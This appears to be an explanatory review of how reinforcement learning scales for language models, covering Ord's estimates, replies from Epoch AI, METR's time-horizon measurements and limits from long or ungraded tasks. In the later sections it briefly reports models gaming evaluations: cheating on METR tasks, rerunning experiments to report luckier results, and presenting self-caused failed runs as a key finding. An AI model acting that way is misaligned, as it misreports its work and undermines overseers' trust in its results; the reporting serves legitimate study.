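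OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate. From early in o1's training to the end of o3's, about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy on another version of the AIME from 26% to 88%. By Ord's rule, ten times more reinforcement learning should also be worth about three times more inference. He found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for equal scores. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which Ord assumes.

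### How 10,000 becomes a million

Ord then estimated how much reinforcement learning would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next.

| Source of the gain | Increase needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times | Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computing |
| Inference | 1,000 times | Two earlier estimates of this trade-off, one of them from board games, apply to today's language models |
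| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times | It needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference on all tasks, as it did on the AIME |

Inference needs 1.5 times as many tenfold steps as pretraining, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many as inference, so the calculation is

$$100^{1.5\times 2}=10^6.$$

Small errors in the ratios change the estimate greatly because the ratios are in the exponent. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold steps as inference, instead of twice as many, the estimate would fall from a million to about 32,000. The calculation also extends straight lines over six tenfold steps, even though the charts cover at most four and Ord suspects that the lines are the middle of an S-shaped curve. He calls the result an educated guess. The charts are decent evidence that reinforcement learning gave a poorer return than inference, but the figure of a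 million could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Poor returns from reinforcement learning matter little while it uses a small share of training computing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining. Ord points out that if OpenAI's step from o1 to o3 raised reinforcement learning from 1% of pretraining computing to 10%, the tenfold increase added only 9% to the total.

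Reinforcement learning's share of computing soon grew, and in July 2025 a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training computing by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. In late 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

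A million-fold increase from there is not feasible. Ord calculates that xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five datacentres and run them on five years' worth of the world's electricity. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase. The paper that grew out of the essay, a month later, allowed for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times. After that, developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

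### Does inefficiency flatten the curve?

Ord connected the shallow slope to how little information each episode provides. A reader of the essay pointed out that this doesn't follow. Suppose that performance grows as $a\log C$, where $C$ is the amount of computing, and that reinforcement learning gets only $1/k$ as much out of each unit. Its performance is then

$$a\log\frac{C}{k}=a\log C-a\log k.$$

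The curve is lower by a constant amount, but its slope is still $a$. The slope falls only if the inefficiency gets worse as training goes on.

Ord accepted this and said that he had meant a looser connection. He also suggested that the inefficiency might get worse as episodes get longer. During R1-Zero's training, answers grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of an episode grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total computing grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much computing allows only ten times as many episodes. If ability depends on the logarithm of the number of episodes, it then grows half as fast with the logarithm of computing as it would if episodes stayed the same length.

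This would explain only part of Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases in computing as pretraining for the same improvement. A developer could also avoid some of the problem by limiting the length of answers. The reader expected better data to help too, because developers had so far increased computing much faster than the supply of training problems. He guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining. Matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning, which is still expensive but far less than the million times implied by Ord's estimate.

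### Are the slopes and costs fixed?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). The group objects that his slopes come from a few points on charts that lacked numbers. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it cost so little, and that methods have probably improved since. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, for example, the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI could double its slope in the same way, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times more. But those experiments used far less computing than o1 and o3, so the improvement may not carry over.

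Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer reasoning, but doubts that the extra cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

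Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them. Falling prices are a good reason to worry less about users' bills, but they don't measure how much a developer gains from more reinforcement learning.

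### Ceilings and speed

Khatri and colleagues studied that question directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and measured its average pass rate on 1,000 others. They found that an S-shaped curve described the results well:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. In the standard run, the ceiling was 0.61, $C_{\text{mid}}$ was about 2,500 GPU-hours and $B$ was 1.92. On this curve, the model makes 79% of its total gain by 5,000 GPU-hours and 99% by 25,000.

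The team's largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half also closely matched the second. However, there was little left to gain in the second half. On the fitted curve, the model had reached 93% of its total improvement by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000.

Several changes raised the ceiling.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
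| Up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Numerical precision matters because one program generates the model's attempts and another trains the model on them, and rounding causes the two programs to compute slightly different probabilities for each token. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the computing for reinforcement learning.

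Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts and how to scale the advantages, mainly changed the speed of improvement. But a component that raises the ceiling of a fragile method can evidently make little difference to a robust one. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their finished method, the ceiling stayed about the same every time, even without the more precise arithmetic. Some methods also improved quickly at first but levelled off lower than slower ones, so a short trial can favour the wrong method.

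### How this differs from pretraining

Researchers usually describe pretraining with power laws like the Chinchilla formula. With its corrected constants, doubling the data removes about 22% of the loss that comes from having too little data. Well past its midpoint, the S-curve becomes a power law too:

$$R_C\approx A-\frac{D}{C^B},$$

where $D=(A-R_0)\,C_{\text{mid}}^B$. At $B=1.92$, however, doubling the computing removes about 74% of the remaining gap. Reinforcement learning in these experiments therefore approached its ceiling quickly, while pretraining keeps improving slowly over many doublings.

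Part of this contrast comes from the set-up. The model practised the same problems repeatedly, whereas a larger pretraining run usually adds new text. A pass rate also can't exceed 1, so any curve must eventually level off. Still, the choice of formula affects the forecast. A power law fitted to the first half of the longest run, leaving out the earliest part, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual ceiling was near 0.65.

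Khatri and colleagues' curve is also much steeper than OpenAI's. On their standard curve, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about ten times more computing, but o1 and o3 were still improving after four tenfold increases in computing. OpenAI may have kept adding problems and improving its methods, which would keep raising the ceiling on performance. If so, the gains in Ord's charts come from those changes as well as from more computing.

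Early in a training run, it is hard to tell how close performance is to its ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to its results from the first 200 updates. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The team then continued to 350 updates, almost doubling the computing. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but a version also trained on programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

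Cheng and colleagues also mention that Meta reported straight-line gains for its model Muse Spark in April 2026. Such a line shows that reinforcement learning was still improving the model when the chart ended, but not how long the improvement will continue.

### What happened after the forecasts

Progress at Anthropic sped up in the year after Ord's essay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

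The estimate is uncertain. It relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A separate METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reports that public models are also improving rapidly and that this improvement is getting harder to measure.

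Ord expected progress to slow, but at Anthropic it has sped up. This doesn't refute his estimate of the slope, which concerned what a developer gains from more computing. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI helping with the research. Ord had mentioned AI-assisted research as something that might speed up progress anyway. METR's finding also doesn't rule out a larger role for reinforcement learning, because Anthropic could have moved computing there from pretraining without increasing the total.

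In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with posts still being added), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning gave Anthropic the same boost as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

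METR leaves some room for this explanation, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. But Anthropic had released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025. The explanation therefore works only if the company substantially expanded its reinforcement learning some months later, or the benefits took that long to appear.

Growth in research computing may also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI will also buy more computing for their experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $K$ is the computing available for experiments. Doubling $K$ alone would speed up progress by 37%. Taking the added computing into account, he attributes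 less than half of the acceleration to AI assistance.

Industry-wide data don't settle the question either. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, while a fourth showed no acceleration. But developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference computing within the same few months, so the comparison can't separate their effects. To separate them, a developer would have to give copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning and test every copy with the same number of tokens.

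## Do long or hard-to-check tasks set a limit on AI capabilities?

Even if developers could keep adding computing power, some tasks might take too long to learn from reward. A model that works on a project for a month and then gets a pass or fail receives at most one bit of information from that result. Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman, who calls one bit per month "a slow way to make progress."

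The argument has three premises:

- An attempt at a long task gives one result, at the end.
- A model needs a great many results to learn a skill by reinforcement.
- To get good at long tasks, a model has to practise on long tasks.

If all three are true, skill at month-long work should come very slowly. Suppose training takes 1,000 rounds, and each round needs fresh attempts by the model that the previous round produced. The attempts within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run one after another. If each attempt takes a month, training would take about 83 years. Even if the model worked ten times as fast as a person, it would take about eight years.

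### Cotra's forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy built this reasoning into a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) In the report's main models, the computing needed for training is roughly

$$C=f\times H\times N,$$

where $f$ is the computing the model uses per second of experience and $N$ is the number of samples it needs, which grows with the size of the network. $H$ is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. Raising $H$ from one second to a month multiplies the cost by 2.6 million.

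Nobody knew what $H$ would be for the skills that matter, so Cotra considered ranges of up to about 17 minutes, up to 12 days and up to 32 years. Cotra gave the two longer ranges together more than twice the weight of the shortest. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because training with short horizons now seemed more plausible.

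The forecast is now only of historical interest, but it depended on whether a model trained mostly on quick feedback can do long tasks, and that question still matters.

### What models could do by late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve has the form

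$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $P$ is the probability of success, $h$ is the length at which it equals one half, and $k$ sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer.

The figures up to early 2026 come from Import AI (2026). The last row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which describes the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Date | Model | Task length |
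|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and others | About a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, that is a 4,800-fold increase in under five years. The exact lengths are uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier set took people 16 hours or more. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's result could be 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

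The trend is more reliable than the task lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that plausible errors in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, multiplying the task length by the same factor may not always be equally hard. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress in the table was therefore easier than it looks.

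*METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which still matches the tenfold yearly growth the post described.

METR's record doesn't refute the long-task argument by itself. Developers spent far more on reinforcement learning over the same years, so they may have paid for the extra results. METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check.

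*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers more varied work. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than about 11 hours. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. METR's chart reached six hours in the same year, so models did much better on checkable tasks than on paid work. But the 2.5% result is older than the last two rows of the table and doesn't show how well later models would do.

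Mathematics gives clearer evidence that models can apply what they practise to new tasks. Ord notes that reasoning models have succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. The models can't have practised on those problems, so they must have used what they learned from other problems. The contest doesn't test month-long work, though, since contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

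### Why models don't need to practise on long tasks

The third premise is the weakest. Models can get much better at long tasks by practising on short ones.

Suppose a task is a chain of steps and the model gets each one right with probability $a$. The longest chain it can complete half the time has

$$n=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln a}$$

steps. At 99% accuracy this is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A model that practises on short tasks until it makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore do tasks ten times as long, without having tried one before.

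METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they can be done independently. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another problem, so the model has to keep track of what it has tried and notice its own mistakes. Models can practise these habits on shorter tasks, but the habits may not carry over to arbitrarily long ones. In the word-problem experiments of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped with problems that had 15 to 20, a modest extension.

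The first premise is also too strong for many tasks, because developers can often check part of the work before the end. For example, a million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, could consist of 10,000 smaller results of 100 lines each, and Lean can quickly check a model's proof of each one. But Lean can't check whether a correct result will help prove the main theorem, so feedback on the choice of what to prove still comes after a long delay.

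Pretraining weakens the second premise. A base model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people plan projects and recover from setbacks, and it needs far fewer results to start using this knowledge than it would need to discover it.

A task's length is also a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Training with GRPO would have taught it almost nothing from either group. It could have learned more from the remaining tasks, which it solved only some of the time, even though they were no shorter.

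The argument still holds for tasks whose real-world outcomes take a long time. A model can write a business plan in minutes, but it can't find out any faster than a person whether the business survives for two years. Training on shorter tasks helps only if those tasks require the same judgment.

### Tasks without a reliable grader

Even a short task can lack a reliable signal for the model to learn from. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when finding out takes a long time. Deciding what to research next is one example.

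How much harder depends on the errors the grader makes. Suppose the model succeeds half the time, and a grader marks each attempt correctly with a probability of 75%, with errors at random. The mark then carries

$$1-H(0.75)=0.19$$

bits about the true result instead of 1, so the developer needs about five times as many attempts for the same information. That is expensive but feasible. If the grader consistently prefers confident answers to correct ones, more attempts only make the model better at sounding confident.

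METR's November update included tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers might use, and the staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so the speed of improvement is hard to estimate. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, it found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but judged the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

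Results from real work are also lower than METR's main chart suggests. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that in November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

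Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures with estimates based on METR's chart. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the actual task length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Faisal gives the actual lengths as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

Some of this gap probably comes from tasks that are impossible or too vague. If 15% of what staff hand over is like this, a model needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with $k=1$, this alone would cut the measured length to a quarter. That would still leave a gap of about eight to ten times that the flawed tasks don't explain.

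### Is ability as uneven as the theory predicts?

Ord expected reinforcement learning to deepen models' abilities in particular areas without broadening them. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, from fashion to Ming dynasty politics, so a better score in one area usually came with improvements elsewhere. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, improves what developers choose to train. Ord cites DeepMind's game-playing programs as precedents. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and an agent that was superhuman at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child.

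In the mechanism Patel suggests, a solution gets the same reward whether the model used careful general reasoning or matched the problem to a familiar type. If matching turns up more often among the early successes, training reinforces it until the model rarely tries anything else. This would explain how a model can win programming contests and still leave obvious bugs in a large project.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested research skill by giving 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The goal was to match SDPO, the self-distillation method that learns from error messages. Neither model had seen SDPO. After adjusting for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical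 runs and reported the luckier results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

The models could measure how well their methods worked, so a missing grader can't explain this failure. The reruns fit Patel's account, because a model that has learned to raise scores by any available means would behave like this. But a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem, since newer models that probably knew about SDPO from their training data still failed to match it. Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several bad results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two similar case studies, in which agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

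Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the standards that employees have to meet. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

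In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Still, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Benchmark scores evidently leave out something that matters at work. The models' weakness at open-ended work also doesn't look permanent, since the best average in October was 65%.

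These results confirm that ability is uneven, but not that reinforcement learning is the cause, since developers may have trained more in some areas than in others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, below Fable 5.1's 167 on the latter. If unevenness came only from the learning method, companies using similar methods should produce models with similar strengths. Ord's explanation allows for such differences, because the choice of training tasks matters more when a method teaches narrowly.

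The choice of tasks doesn't explain everything either. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs that staff gave them but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI has strong reasons to want agents that can do this coding, and programs can test much of the code. The agents may fail partly because companies rarely publish such code, which leaves little of it for pretraining. Researchers likewise publish finished papers more often than the decisions and dead ends behind them.

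The best test of Ord's prediction would be to train a model with reinforcement learning in one field and measure how its performance changes in many unrelated ones. The Remote Labor Index covers a wide enough range of projects to be useful for this, as long as the developer has not trained the model on similar freelance work.

### When inefficient training pays

Models that learn in a narrow and wasteful way can still automate a great deal of work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training a model because what the model learns can be used in billions of sessions. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never finish, and even if they did, they could work on only one project at a time.

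If teaching a skill costs $F$ and people use it $n$ times, the training adds $F/n$ to the cost of each use. A skill that costs $100 million to teach adds 10 cents per use over a billion uses, but $10,000 per use over 10,000 uses, in which case hiring a person is probably cheaper. Expensive training therefore makes financial sense for tasks that many customers share, such as preparing accounts or fixing common kinds of bug, but not for rare tasks unless the skill transfers from a more common one.

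It also fails for knowledge that doesn't exist until the job begins. An employee gradually learns which customers complain, why an old system has an odd design and whose approval a change needs. A developer can't train a model on this in advance, and what the model learns at one company may be useless at the next. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly present such unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

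METR's chart and the Remote Labor Index barely test this kind of learning. METR compares its tasks to work for a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project, and the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which usually come with a self-contained brief. Both benchmarks therefore favour skills that a developer can train into a model once and sell to many customers.

Patel says that AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how models can learn from little data. Ordinary models have also begun to improve with practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Fable 5.2 were the first to get substantially better over ten plays of a board game. But a game has fixed rules and ends with a clear result, while an employee may wait months to find out whether a decision was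 right.
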